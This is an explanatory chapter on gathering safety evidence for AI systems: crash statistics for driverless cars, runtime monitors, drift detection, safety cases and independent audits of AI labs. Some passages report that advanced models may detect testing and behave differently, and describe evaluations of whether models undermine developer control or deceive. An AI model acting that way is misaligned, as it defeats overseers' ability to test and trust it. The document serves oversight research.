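The limits of 3% and 0.6% come from the same arithmetic as the test results discussed earlier. With *p* as the chance of failure in each mile, hour or case, solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives the number *n* that the system must complete without a failure:

*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −ln(0.05) / *p* ≈ 3 / *p*

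The approximation works because ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p* when *p* is small. For the forklift company, which accepts one injury per million operating hours, *n* is three million hours. A fleet of 100 trucks, each running 5,000 hours a year, would need six years without an injury to reach that total.

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, applied this calculation to self-driving cars. In 2013, US roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. Self-driving cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 test cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 mph, would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. When the study was published, Google's self-driving cars (later Waymo's) had driven about 1.3 million miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone cannot show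 that such cars are safe enough before they go on sale.

The figure of 275 million miles is a minimum because it assumes no deaths. Supporting the same claim would take about 435 million miles after one death and about 580 million after two. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles if deaths occurred at the same rate as with human drivers.

Two objections to the report don't change its conclusion. The blog Driverless Future argues that the calculation should count fatal crashes instead of deaths, because one crash can kill several people. By its figures, this raises the minimum to about 300 million miles. Ladkin (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a mailing list of safety engineers, complains that the report doesn't mention two aerospace papers published more than two decades earlier.

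Waymo has now driven about as far as the calculation requires. Its cars had covered 271.3 million miles with no human driver by the end of June 2026, about 100 million of them in the previous six months, so the total would have passed 275 million in July. That distance would support the claim only if nobody had died in a crash involving one of the cars, and Waymo doesn't publish deaths as a separate category. But it has driven far enough to compare less severe outcomes.

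### Waymo's crash record

Waymo compares its crash rates with those of human drivers in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It counts crashes regardless of who was at fault. The human benchmark comes from police crash reports and estimates of miles driven. It covers passenger vehicles on the types of road Waymo uses, excluding freeways. Waymo gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most.

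| Outcome | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77% to 85% |

The intervals in the table are based on the number of Waymo crashes (about 3, 183 and 80) and don't account for errors in the benchmark. For example, Waymo raised the human injury rate to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%.

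Both rates in the table count the vehicles involved in crashes. Most crashes involve more than one vehicle, so this rate is higher than the rate of crashes. Nationally, there were 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles in 2022, involving 3.3 vehicles. Comparing a fleet's crashed-vehicle rate with the national crash rate would make the fleet look about 1.7 times as bad as it is.

The improvement varies by type of crash. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with the 404 predicted by the benchmark. In front-to-rear crashes the numbers were 88 and 169, a much smaller reduction. In most of these the driverless car was probably the one in front. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) examines crashes of driverless cars from several companies between 2021 and 2024. In the more severe rear-end crashes, the driverless car hit the vehicle ahead about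 12 times for every 100 times another vehicle hit it from behind. Abrupt braking could produce this ratio by causing more hits from behind, but Jang found no sign of this.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US insurers fund, made its own comparison of Waymo's cars with human drivers. It took the crash reports that companies must file with the federal government, removed duplicates and incidents that weren't real crashes, and judged which of the rest a reasonable person would have reported to the police. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer of these police-reportable crashes than human drivers over about 50 million miles, and 81% fewer injury crashes. The reduction in police-reportable crashes was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 4% higher than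 that of human drivers, based on few crashes.

The institute's figure for injuries is very close to Waymo's, so Waymo's choice of method probably doesn't explain the result. The two analyses are not fully independent, though, since both use Waymo's crash reports and mileage.

### Criticisms of the comparison

One objection to Waymo's safety comparisons is that the average human driver is easier to beat than a sober, attentive one. Waymo replies that it wants to measure how its cars affect current road safety, and that nobody records how many miles such careful drivers cover. It also points to a study of insurance claims conducted with the reinsurer Swiss Re. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), Waymo's cars had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers overall, and 90% fewer than people driving recent models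 with modern safety features. This answers only part of the objection, because the drivers of newer cars can include drunk drivers too. Still, to match Waymo, careful drivers would need to have less than a fifth as many injury crashes as the average driver.

Driverless cars also often have nobody inside to get hurt. Jang found that 52% of their crashes happened with no passengers on board. Among the more severe crashes, 28% of those involving driverless cars injured someone, compared with 66% of those involving human drivers. Counting only driverless cars with passengers raises the 28% to 44%, so empty cars account for about 42% of the gap. Waymo replies that its measures include people outside the car and that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside. The reduction in airbag crashes is as large as the reduction in injury crashes, so empty seats cannot explain most of Waymo's advantage.

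The objection about deaths is harder to answer because, at the national rate, human drivers would cause only about three deaths in 271 million miles, so even a record of no deaths would barely count as evidence of an improvement. Waymo accepts that it has too few miles to assess deaths separately and includes them in the category of serious injuries. It also cites its simulated reconstructions of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided all the crashes when it replaced the driver who started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results are encouraging, but they don't cover any new kinds of fatal error that the software may introduce, because the reconstructions are of crashes caused by human drivers.

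Waymo changed its software and vehicles many times during the count, so the average doesn't describe any single version. The company replies that splitting the data would leave too few crashes for firm conclusions, that recent miles make up much of the total, and that it assesses every new version before release. At its recent pace of about 17 million miles a month, the fleet has around 11 injury crashes a month. A new version that doubled this rate would probably stand out within a month or two. Serious crashes happen about once every five months, so a doubling of that rate could go unnoticed for years.

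The record also applies only to the conditions in which Waymo collected it. Quartz (2026) notes that the cars keep to urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. The cities get little snow, and the comparison leaves out freeways, so Waymo would need new evidence for both.

### Runtime monitors

A runtime monitor is meant to act before people are hurt, whereas crash statistics are available only afterward. Besides checking outputs against fixed limits, the monitor can measure the quality of the input, such as the sharpness of a camera image, or how much the input differs from the training data. It can also check the model's stated uncertainty, compare the model's output with data from another sensor, or measure the model's response time.

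Most of these measurements produce a score, and the developer has to choose the score that triggers an alarm. Suppose the forklifts make 1,000 trips a day, and dirt on the lens makes the model unreliable on ten of them. A monitor scores how unusual the images look. Trips with a clean lens score 0 on average and trips with a dirty lens score 3, both with a standard deviation of 1.

| Alarm threshold | False alarms a day | Dirty-lens trips missed a day |
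|---|---|---|
| 1 | 157 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 23 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 1 | 5 |

At the lowest threshold, the monitor catches nearly every dirty lens, but if each alarm takes a supervisor two minutes, false alarms take up more than five hours a day. Supervisors will soon start restarting trucks without looking. At the highest threshold, the monitor misses half of the dirty lenses. To reduce both kinds of error at once, the company needs a better measurement, such as a sensor that detects dirt on the lens directly.

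The system needs a fallback after an alarm. The forklift might slow to walking pace at the first alarm and stop if the alarm continues. A hospital could return to routine checks by nurses if its sepsis model fails. In Utah's prescribing pilots, the AI has to stop and pass the case to a person if the patient's condition seems to be getting worse, their identity or records don't match, or they ask.

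Stopping is not always safe. A forklift that stops in front of a fire exit creates another hazard, and an aircraft can't stop in flight. Fallbacks also run rarely, so a fault in one may stay hidden until it is needed. Companies should therefore trigger fallbacks in tests and check whether they work in time.

### Detecting drift

A system can also get worse gradually, without any single input looking strange. Drift detection compares recent data with data from a reference period to find such changes. Testers can track the inputs (such as patients' ages), the outputs (such as the share of patients who trigger an alarm) or the accuracy of the outputs.

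Suppose a sepsis model normally raises an alarm for 12% of patients and a hospital admits 1,000 patients a week. The weekly share will vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about one percentage point. If the hospital investigates every change of more than two standard deviations, it will get a false warning about once every 20 weeks. If it tracks 50 such measurements, it will get two or three false warnings a week on average.

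Raising the limit to three standard deviations reduces false warnings to about one every seven weeks across all 50 measurements, but it also slows detection. If a change in laboratory equipment lowers the true alarm rate from 12% to 10%, the higher limit will detect it in about one week in eight, compared with nearly one in two at the lower limit. Adding up small deviations over several weeks finds a lasting change faster than judging each week separately.

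Some drift doesn't affect the model's inputs or outputs. If a new strain of bacteria makes the same symptoms more dangerous, the model's scores will look normal while its predictions become less accurate. The hospital can detect this only by comparing the predictions with patient outcomes, which can take a long time to learn. In the Swedish screening trial, it took two years to count the missed cancers.

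Methods for monitoring AI systems after release are still immature. The US standards institute NIST held three workshops in 2025 with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies, and reviewed 87 papers. The resulting report, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), found agreement that such monitoring is necessary, but few validated methods and no common vocabulary. It lists detecting drift among the unsolved problems, and how often to monitor among the open questions. It also says that testing before release may not be enough for advanced models, because some can detect that they are being tested and may behave differently in use.

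When a company confirms drift, it can adjust the alarm threshold, retrain the model or return to an earlier version. The old model's failure-free hours don't automatically count as evidence for the retrained one, so the company has to test again and may need to repeat some stages of release.

### Incident reports and the hazard analysis

Monitors detect only the problems they were designed to detect. Reports from users and bystanders can reveal others. Suppose a forklift stops half a metre from a worker carrying a large sheet of cardboard. Nobody is hurt, but the company can learn almost as much as it would from an accident.

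1. The worker reports the near miss, and the company saves the truck's sensor data and software version.
2. Engineers replay the data and find that the model did not recognise a person behind the cardboard.
3. Analysts add this to the hazard analysis as a cause of a missing brake command. They look for similar causes, such as people behind trolleys or ladders.
4. The team writes a new test requirement, collects images and retrains the model. It then repeats all the old tests, because retraining can make a model worse at things it used to do well.
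5. The new version goes through silent running and a limited release before it reaches every truck.

Incident data can also correct the assumptions behind a safety target, such as the forklift company's assumption about how often workers jump aside when the model fails to detect them.

Evidence from live operation depends on people reporting what they see. Workers who expect blame for a near miss will keep quiet about it, and the company may then wrongly take the lack of reports as evidence that the system is safe.

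The reports may leave out important facts. In the federal data on automated cars, companies fill in a form for each crash and describe it in words. Jang used a language model to judge from the descriptions whether each crash was serious enough to report to the police. In 18% of the crashes where the form recorded an airbag deployment, the description omitted it and the model judged the crash too minor to report. The wording also affected who appeared to have hit whom. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the automated car had struck the other vehicle, but the model concluded this from the description in only seven.

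### From incident counts to rates

A rising number of incidents may mean that a system has become more dangerous, or that more people are using it or reporting problems. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, propose estimating harm and exposure separately. For automated vehicles in the US, they count 537 incidents with injury or property damage in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025. They estimate that miles driven rose from 57 million to 187 million, so the rate fell from 9.4 incidents per million miles to about 5.4.

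The apparent improvement is uncertain. Most companies don't have to publish their mileage, so the 2025 figure is partly extrapolated from Waymo's. The federal reporting rules also changed in 2025. IIHS explains that companies previously had to report very minor incidents, such as a car scraping its underside on the way into a car park. Some of the fall in the rate may therefore come from the new rules.

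Incident rates are also hard to interpret when the incidents and miles come from different places. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) calculates 1.67 incidents per million miles, but it divides incidents from several places by miles driven only in California. The paper warns against drawing strong conclusions from the rate's similarity to human crash rates.

Between January and April 2026, Mengesha and colleagues consulted 42 AI risk and safety professionals, 31 by video and 11 in writing, about how they follow incidents. Participants mostly relied on news alerts, personal contacts and occasional searches. Compliance teams in financial firms passed news links around informally. Apart from the methods the researchers were proposing, participants most often requested more incident data and better ways to filter it.

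The researchers also sent a questionnaire to 44 people, 29 of whom had taken part in the consultations. About 90% said that better methods for tracking incidents were needed or greatly needed. Around 80% said they would have time to apply the proposed method themselves, and 95% would use other people's results if they could trust them.

These answers show interest among people who already follow AI risk, many of whom had first heard the researchers explain the project. The answers are weaker evidence about high-consequence industries, because only two of the 42 consultation participants and none of the 44 questionnaire respondents worked in healthcare.

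One result also fits poorly with the researchers' claim that respondents had particular difficulty telling which risks are increasing. On the published scale, 23 of the 44 respondents rated this as easy or very easy, and only 13 rated it as hard or very hard. Either the scale's labels are reversed, or many of these professionals trust their news alerts more than the researchers think they should.

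## Safety cases and independent assessment

When a company is ready to release an AI system, its safety evidence is usually scattered across hazard tables, test reports, simulations and incident logs. A safety case connects this evidence in a single written argument that the system is safe. Some engineers call it an assurance case, because the same structure can support claims about security or reliability.

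### The parts of a safety case

Suppose a hospital wants an AI tool to set the order in which radiologists read chest X-rays. The tool looks for collapsed lungs, which can kill within hours, and moves suspicious images to the front of the queue. Radiologists still read every image. A small safety case for this tool could have the following parts.

| Part | Purpose | Content in this example |
|---|---|---|
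| Top claim | States what the case has to establish | The tool is safe enough to set the reading order |
| Context | Says where the claim applies and what "safe enough" means | Adults at this hospital. Radiologists must read 85% of X-rays showing a collapsed lung within 15 minutes, and all other X-rays within four hours |
| Sub-claims | Break the top claim into smaller claims that are easier to check | The tool flags at least 90% of collapsed lungs. Radiologists read at least 95% of flagged X-rays within 15 minutes. They read the rest within four hours |
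| Argument | Explains why the sub-claims are enough | 90% × 95% = 85.5%, which is above the required 85% |
| Evidence | Supports each sub-claim | The tool flagged 374 of 400 collapsed lungs on old X-rays. In a trial, radiologists read 585 of 600 flagged X-rays in time, and no other X-ray waited more than three and a half hours |
| Assumptions | State what the case takes for granted | The hospital keeps the same scanners and settings |

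Both test results are above what the sub-claims require, even allowing for chance. The 95% confidence intervals start at about 90.6% for the tool and 95.9% for the radiologists.

### Two doubts that would defeat the case

Safety engineers use the term "defeater" for a doubt that would undermine a claim. Two defeaters show how a safety case with good numbers can still be wrong.

A radiologist reviewing the 400 test images notices that 300 show a chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung. The tool flagged 299 of these but only 75 of the other 100, so it has partly learned to recognise the treatment. The patients without a drain are the ones who urgently need a reading. For them, the calculation becomes 75% × 95%, or about 71%. Luke Oakden-Rayner and colleagues described this flaw in a real model in 2020.

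To answer this doubt, the developer would have to retrain the tool with more images of untreated patients and then test it only on new images of untreated patients. If it flagged 374 out of 400, the original sub-claim would be as well supported as it first appeared.

A nurse points out that the trial ran on weekdays with three radiologists on duty, but at night one radiologist covers the whole hospital. This could delay the reading of flagged X-rays, and a more accurate model would not remove the delay. Suppose a third of patients with collapsed lungs arrive at night and the night radiologist reads only 70% of their flagged X-rays in time. The share read in time across day and night then falls to about 88%, and 90% × 88% is just under 80%.

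The hospital could answer the nurse with records from night shifts. About 60 flagged X-rays in a row, all read within 15 minutes, would support the 95% figure. Otherwise it could add a second radiologist on call, or narrow the top claim to daytime use.

Specialists disagree about how much confidence in a safety case should come from answering doubts about it. Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024), in *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, describe two views. One is that answering a doubt only restores the confidence people had before it was raised. The other is that finding and answering doubts justifies additional confidence. The additional confidence seems deserved when a team has searched seriously for doubts, but not when it has raised and answered only trivial ones.

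### UL 4600 and AMLAS

UL 4600 is a standard for vehicles and other products that operate without human supervision. The US standards organisation UL first published it in 2020. A company that follows it must produce a safety case for the whole product, covering hazards, the operating domain, machine learning, maintenance and the people who will encounter the product. Under each topic, the standard lists points to address and common pitfalls, and grades the points from mandatory to recommended.

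The company also has to choose safety performance indicators, which are measurements that would show if a claim in the safety case stopped being true. For the X-ray tool, one indicator could be the weekly share of flagged images that radiologists read within 15 minutes. An independent assessor then checks the case against UL 4600. The standard sets no maximum crash rate or other pass mark, so conformity shows that a company has argued its case on the required topics, not that its product has reached a particular level of safety.

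AMLAS, short for Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems, covers only the learned component. Richard Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York published it in 2021. It has six stages, and each produces documents and a template argument for the developer to complete.

1. The developer describes the component's role and surroundings, and the safety requirements that the wider system places on it.
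2. The developer turns those into measurable requirements for the model and explains why they are sufficient.
3. The developer specifies what data is needed, judged by its relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance. It then collects separate sets for development, internal testing and verification.
4. The developer trains the model, logs the main design choices and tests the model internally.
5. Testers verify the model on data that the development team has not seen.
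6. The developer integrates the model into the system, tests it there and shows how the system copes with the model's errors.

AMLAS would have required the developer of the X-ray tool to justify the mix of patients at the data stage, which would have been a good opportunity to notice the chest drains. It would be less helpful with the night shift because the component's requirements come from outside AMLAS and the delay is a matter of staffing. UL 4600 covers the whole product, so a similar standard for hospitals would be more likely to reveal the delay.

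### Interviews with people who write safety cases

Cheng, Goodrum and colleagues invited 45 people and interviewed nine for *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018). The interviewees included developers, safety analysts, university researchers and two assessors from a US federal certifying agency. Seven of the nine valued safety cases as a way for developers and assessors to communicate. One assessor said the structure of a safety case makes it easier to tell a manufacturer exactly what the problem is.

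The interviewees considered the size of safety cases the greatest difficulty. Engineers often draw a safety case as a tree of boxes, and a large tree is hard to navigate. The few commercial tools, such as ASCE and TurboAC, either handled large cases poorly or served a narrow field, and three interviewees used tools built in-house. Teams also struggled to keep a case up to date because they had no effective way to work out how a software change affected it. This problem is probably worse when developers often retrain a machine-learning product.

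The 2024 study by Diemert and colleagues focused on how people decide whether to believe a safety case. The researchers interviewed 19 people with an average of 16 years' experience in assurance. Nine had worked on safety cases for cars. Fifteen had used Goal Structuring Notation, a standard way to draw a safety case as a tree, and 13 had written cases in ordinary prose. Twelve said that they or their organisations wrote safety cases to comply with a standard, regulation or contract.

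| Way of checking a safety case | Interviewees who had used it, out of 19 |
|---|---|
| Review by colleagues or independent reviewers | 19 |
| Raising defeaters | 12 |
| Checklists, some based on standards such as UL 4600 | 9 |
| Going through each step of the reasoning in turn | 5 |

Only six of the 19 had used the results of such checks to support a decision to deploy a system. Fourteen had used them to communicate with managers and others with an interest in the system.

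Researchers have also proposed ways to calculate a single confidence figure for a whole case. Only two interviewees had used one on a real system, and 13 had a negative opinion of them. One objection was the amount of work involved. Diemert and colleagues describe a method that needs four numbers for each item at the end of a branch and three for each claim above. They cite an industrial safety case with about 500 elements. If 300 of those were at the ends of branches, analysts would have to supply about 1,800 numbers, mostly by judgement.

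The result is also hard to interpret. If a top claim needs ten sub-claims to be true, and each has an independent 95% chance of being true, the chance that all ten are true is about 60%. If the sub-claims are either all true or all false, it is 95%. Analysts rarely know which case is closer to the truth. Several interviewees feared that managers would trust such a number too much.

The most common barriers to checking a case properly were extra work, which 13 people mentioned, and inadequate guidance, which 12 mentioned. Seven described problems with safety culture, such as avoiding checks because the results might create more work.

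Both studies recruited partly or wholly through personal contacts and included only people who worked with safety cases, so they can't show how many companies don't write them. The popularity of defeaters in the 2024 study may partly reflect whom the researchers knew.

### Confirmation bias and opposing risk cases

Leveson, the developer of STPA, objected to safety cases in 2011 because people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to notice the evidence that it is. Some of the practitioners Cheng and colleagues interviewed similarly worried that manufacturers write their own arguments and may leave out unfavorable information.

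The best-known failure of a safety case involved an aircraft without AI. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Its safety case should have identified the fire hazard but did not. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, found that the people responsible had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown successfully for 30 years. He recommended renaming safety cases "risk cases" to direct attention to what could go wrong.

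*Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) proposes a stronger remedy for advanced AI. Reviewers would consider a risk case alongside the developer's safety case, as a court hears both sides. The people writing the risk case would need good access to the evidence. In the hospital example, they could not have found the chest drains without seeing the test images, or the night-time delay without knowing the staff rota.

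Raising defeaters applies the same idea but takes fewer resources, because the original team can do it. One interviewee in the 2024 study worked for an organisation that had written safety cases for several product releases. The first time the team deliberately looked for doubts, it found about 25 problems it had not seen before, about 12 of them hard to fix. This is one person's account, but it suggests that ordinary review had missed a lot.

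Defeaters have drawbacks too. Interviewees said they didn't know when to stop looking for them. Some worried that answered doubts left in the document would invite criticism from readers unfamiliar with the method. Authors can also reword ordinary claims as doubts, which makes a case look more thoroughly challenged than it was.

### What companies publish

Companies seldom publish complete safety cases, because these contain trade secrets and describe the risks that remain. Aurora, a US developer of self-driving trucks, published the framework of its case in 2021. The top claim is that its vehicles are acceptably safe to operate on public roads, and the five sub-claims are that they are proficient, fail-safe, continuously improving, resilient and trustworthy. Outsiders can use the framework to look for missing topics, but it doesn't contain the evidence needed to check the claims.

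Waymo has published its twelve readiness criteria and much of its crash data, but not all the evidence behind each release decision. Outsiders, including the insurance institute, have analyzed its crash record, but their reviews don't cover the company's whole internal safety argument.

Anthropic, which develops general-purpose AI models, publishes risk reports that serve a similar purpose to safety cases. It gave outside reviewers a private version of its August 2026 report and other confidential data. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, examined the danger from AI that carries out AI research. A simple pass or fail would not have captured METR's findings. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but it questioned a claim supporting that conclusion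 because it thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

### Certification bodies and embedded assessors

The value of an outside assessment depends on its scope, the assessors' access to evidence, their independence and their right to publish. These conditions differ between certification bodies and the outside assessors at AI laboratories.

A certification body, such as Germany's TÜV SÜD, checks a product or process against a published standard and issues a certificate if it conforms. The company pays for the work, which creates a conflict of interest. A national accreditation body can limit this conflict by checking whether the certifier is competent and impartial. The public usually sees the certificate but not the full report.

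AI laboratories have no comparable standard to certify against. In September 2026 the heads of several laboratories promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team "employee-like access". Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets out conditions for independence, one of which is that evaluators should hold no shares in the company they evaluate. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six METR employees have company equipment and workspace.

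OpenAI followed in November. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes one of the larger projects, in which six people will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine their developers' control. They will look at training, testing and use inside the company. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a smaller project, in which Transluce staff will spend six weeks from early December reviewing some of the tests that OpenAI uses to detect deception and similar behaviour.

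| | Typical certification body | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Conformity with a published standard | Risks from the company's models, including AI-driven research | Quality of selected safety tests |
| Access | The evidence that the standard calls for | Internal tools, data and staff interviews | A few models, selected tests, records of past runs and safety documents |
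| Payment | The company pays | None, but free use of models | None, but free computing and workspace |
| Publication | Usually only the certificate | A report, which the company can redact | A report, which the company can redact, with no results on unreleased models |

Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but it can remove confidential information. METR's first long report from inside the company examined how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. The work took more than eleven weeks and included about fifteen staff interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR disclosed in the report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most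 informative. Anthropic said it was removing information that could help competitors.

METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and list the important evidence it couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know how much they are taking on trust, which they usually can't tell from a certificate, but they can't check the reasoning themselves.

OpenAI's arrangement has drawn more criticism. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce says its own access is not comparable. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx objected that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. Apollo's assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee the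 company hasn't approved in advance.

OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. Confidentiality is a reasonable concern, but an employee who knows about a problem may not want the company to know they are talking to an assessor. Requiring approval for these conversations in advance therefore weakens one of the best ways to find what the documents omit.

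The assessors have some ways to expose such limits. Transluce will publish which requests for access OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. Transluce can also take disputes to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the full report. Apollo Research also has the right to describe the conditions and limits of its work.

Refusing payment removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but the assessors still depend on the company for access. OpenAI must approve the Transluce staff who take part and decides whether to grant further access. The two organizations have agreed to plan a fuller assessment in early 2027, but have not settled the details. An assessor who expects to need the company's permission again has a reason to avoid offending it, even if nobody applies pressure.

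Evaluators also need skill and a clear question, in addition to access. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, said evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter too. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers state their safety claims and evaluators try to verify or disprove them. This would make an assessment more like the review of a safety case, and readers could see which claims nobody had examined.

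These assessments concern general-purpose models and their developers. A hospital that builds a diagnostic tool on one of these models still needs a safety case covering its own patients, staff and equipment.

### Assurance levels and a pilot framework

An audit can be anything from a week reviewing public documents to months of work inside a company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels to indicate how much confidence an audit deserves.

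- Level 1 corresponds to the best practice at the time of the proposal, in January 2026. Auditors still rely heavily on information from the company. The researchers recommend this level as a baseline for developers of the most capable models.
- Level 2 requires more confidential information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader look at the whole organisation. They recommend it as a near-term goal for the leading companies.
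- Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. At level 4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company.

METR's work at Anthropic has some features of level 2, such as access to confidential data and staff, although it focuses on particular risks. Transluce's six-week review is much narrower. Levels like these would help readers compare the two reviews if someone other than the auditor or the company checked the rating.

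Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to disclose their financial ties and observe a waiting period before moving to or from a company they audit. Audit findings would lapse when the assumptions behind them no longer hold, for example after a major change to the model. A separate body would supervise the auditors, as one supervises the accountants who audit companies in the United States. Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that carry out such assessments, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. They know the practical problems well, but their organisations could benefit if audits became common.

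A framework from Carnegie Mellon University is meant for a wider range of organisations. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) gives assessors four tools: a chart of who is responsible for what, interview questions for leaders, developers, users and the people the system affects, a rubric of good practice, and a template for the final report. Assessors also examine data and test results. They can start during development, when problems are cheaper to fix.

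The researchers tried the framework on a private company's tool for labelling business documents and a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance, and interviewed six experts. They report early evidence that the framework is usable and reveals problems specific to each system. They also found that assessors need flexibility and that the timing of an assessment matters.

The pilot is only modest evidence for high-consequence uses. The researchers applied their own framework, so the pilot doesn't show whether other assessors would reach the same findings. Neither tool controlled a vehicle, a machine or a medical treatment, although a wrong decision about housing can do serious harm. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown that better processes cause better outcomes, and that doing so would take long-term studies.

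### Obstacles in the UK market

The UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) examines what prevents independent assessment from becoming routine. It counts more than 524 companies in the UK's AI assurance market, which contributed about £1 billion to the economy in 2024, but independent firms make up a relatively small part of that market.

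The roadmap identifies the quality of AI assurance as one of the main obstacles. According to a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon, it is unclear what standards AI assurance should meet, and the UK's national accreditation body has not accredited the existing certifications. A hospital therefore has little way to judge the quality of an assessor it might hire.

Firms also struggle to find assessors with the right skills, which include machine learning, law and ethics, data governance and technical standards. High-consequence uses require knowledge of the field as well. Someone assessing the X-ray tool would need to know enough about radiology to recognise a chest drain, and enough about statistics to see why it matters.

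The UK government that left office in 2026 had promised to bring together a consortium to work towards an AI assurance profession, and to develop a framework of the skills the profession needs. It had also promised a fund for new assurance methods.

The third obstacle is access to information, since even a skilled assessor can do little without it. According to the law firm Wiggin (2025), the consortium is to determine what information assessors need, then consider measures such as technical systems that give them access or government-backed guidelines on sharing information. Guidelines would help cooperative companies, but a company with something to hide could ignore them.

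## Questionnaire surveys of industry practice

To find out how common a practice is, researchers send the same questions to many organisations and count the answers. Interviews with a few dozen engineers or assessors can't show this, though they can reveal how some teams work. Survey percentages can be far from the truth even when everyone answers honestly.

### Choosing whom to ask

Suppose researchers want to know what share of companies with driverless forklifts test them on kneeling workers. The population is all companies with driverless forklifts. To contact them, the researchers need a list, called a sampling frame, such as a trade association's membership list. If 600 of 1,000 such companies are members, and 70% of members but only 30% of the others run the test, the true share is 54%. Even a survey that reached every member would give a figure of 70%.

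Hospitals are unusually easy to list. The American Hospital Association (AHA) runs an annual survey that researchers treat as a complete count of US hospitals, and its information technology supplement, which goes to all of them, has included questions about AI since 2023. Nobody has a similar list of all the companies that build or use high-consequence AI, so researchers often recruit through personal contacts and mailing lists, which probably reach people who already care about safety.

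Survey researchers also have to decide whether to count companies or systems, because the two counts can give very different percentages, both of them correct. For example, if two companies have one AI system each, a third has 98, and only the third tests its systems, then 33% of companies test their systems but 98% of systems are tested.

### Who answers for the organisation

In a survey of companies, one employee has to answer for the whole company. The American Hospital Association (AHA) writes to each hospital's chief executive and asks that the person who knows most about health technology, usually the chief information officer, complete its survey.

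The person who answers a survey for a hospital may not know how the hospital tests its models. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025), a US government brief, analyses hospitals' answers about predictive AI, software that estimates the chance of an event such as sepsis or a missed appointment. In 2024, 66% of the hospitals using it said a specialist committee was accountable for evaluating the models, while only 55% named a senior executive such as the chief information officer. Asked what share of their hospital's models had been evaluated, 15% of respondents answered "don't know" for accuracy and 21% for bias.

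Large hospital chains add a different problem. If one office answers for every hospital in a chain, 50 completed forms may contain one person's knowledge. For groups of *m* hospitals whose answers have a correlation of *ρ*, *n* forms carry about as much information as this many independent ones:

effective sample size = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

With 2,080 hospitals in groups of ten and a correlation of 0.5 within each group, the effective sample size is about 380. The margin of error for a result near 70% then rises from two percentage points to nearly five.

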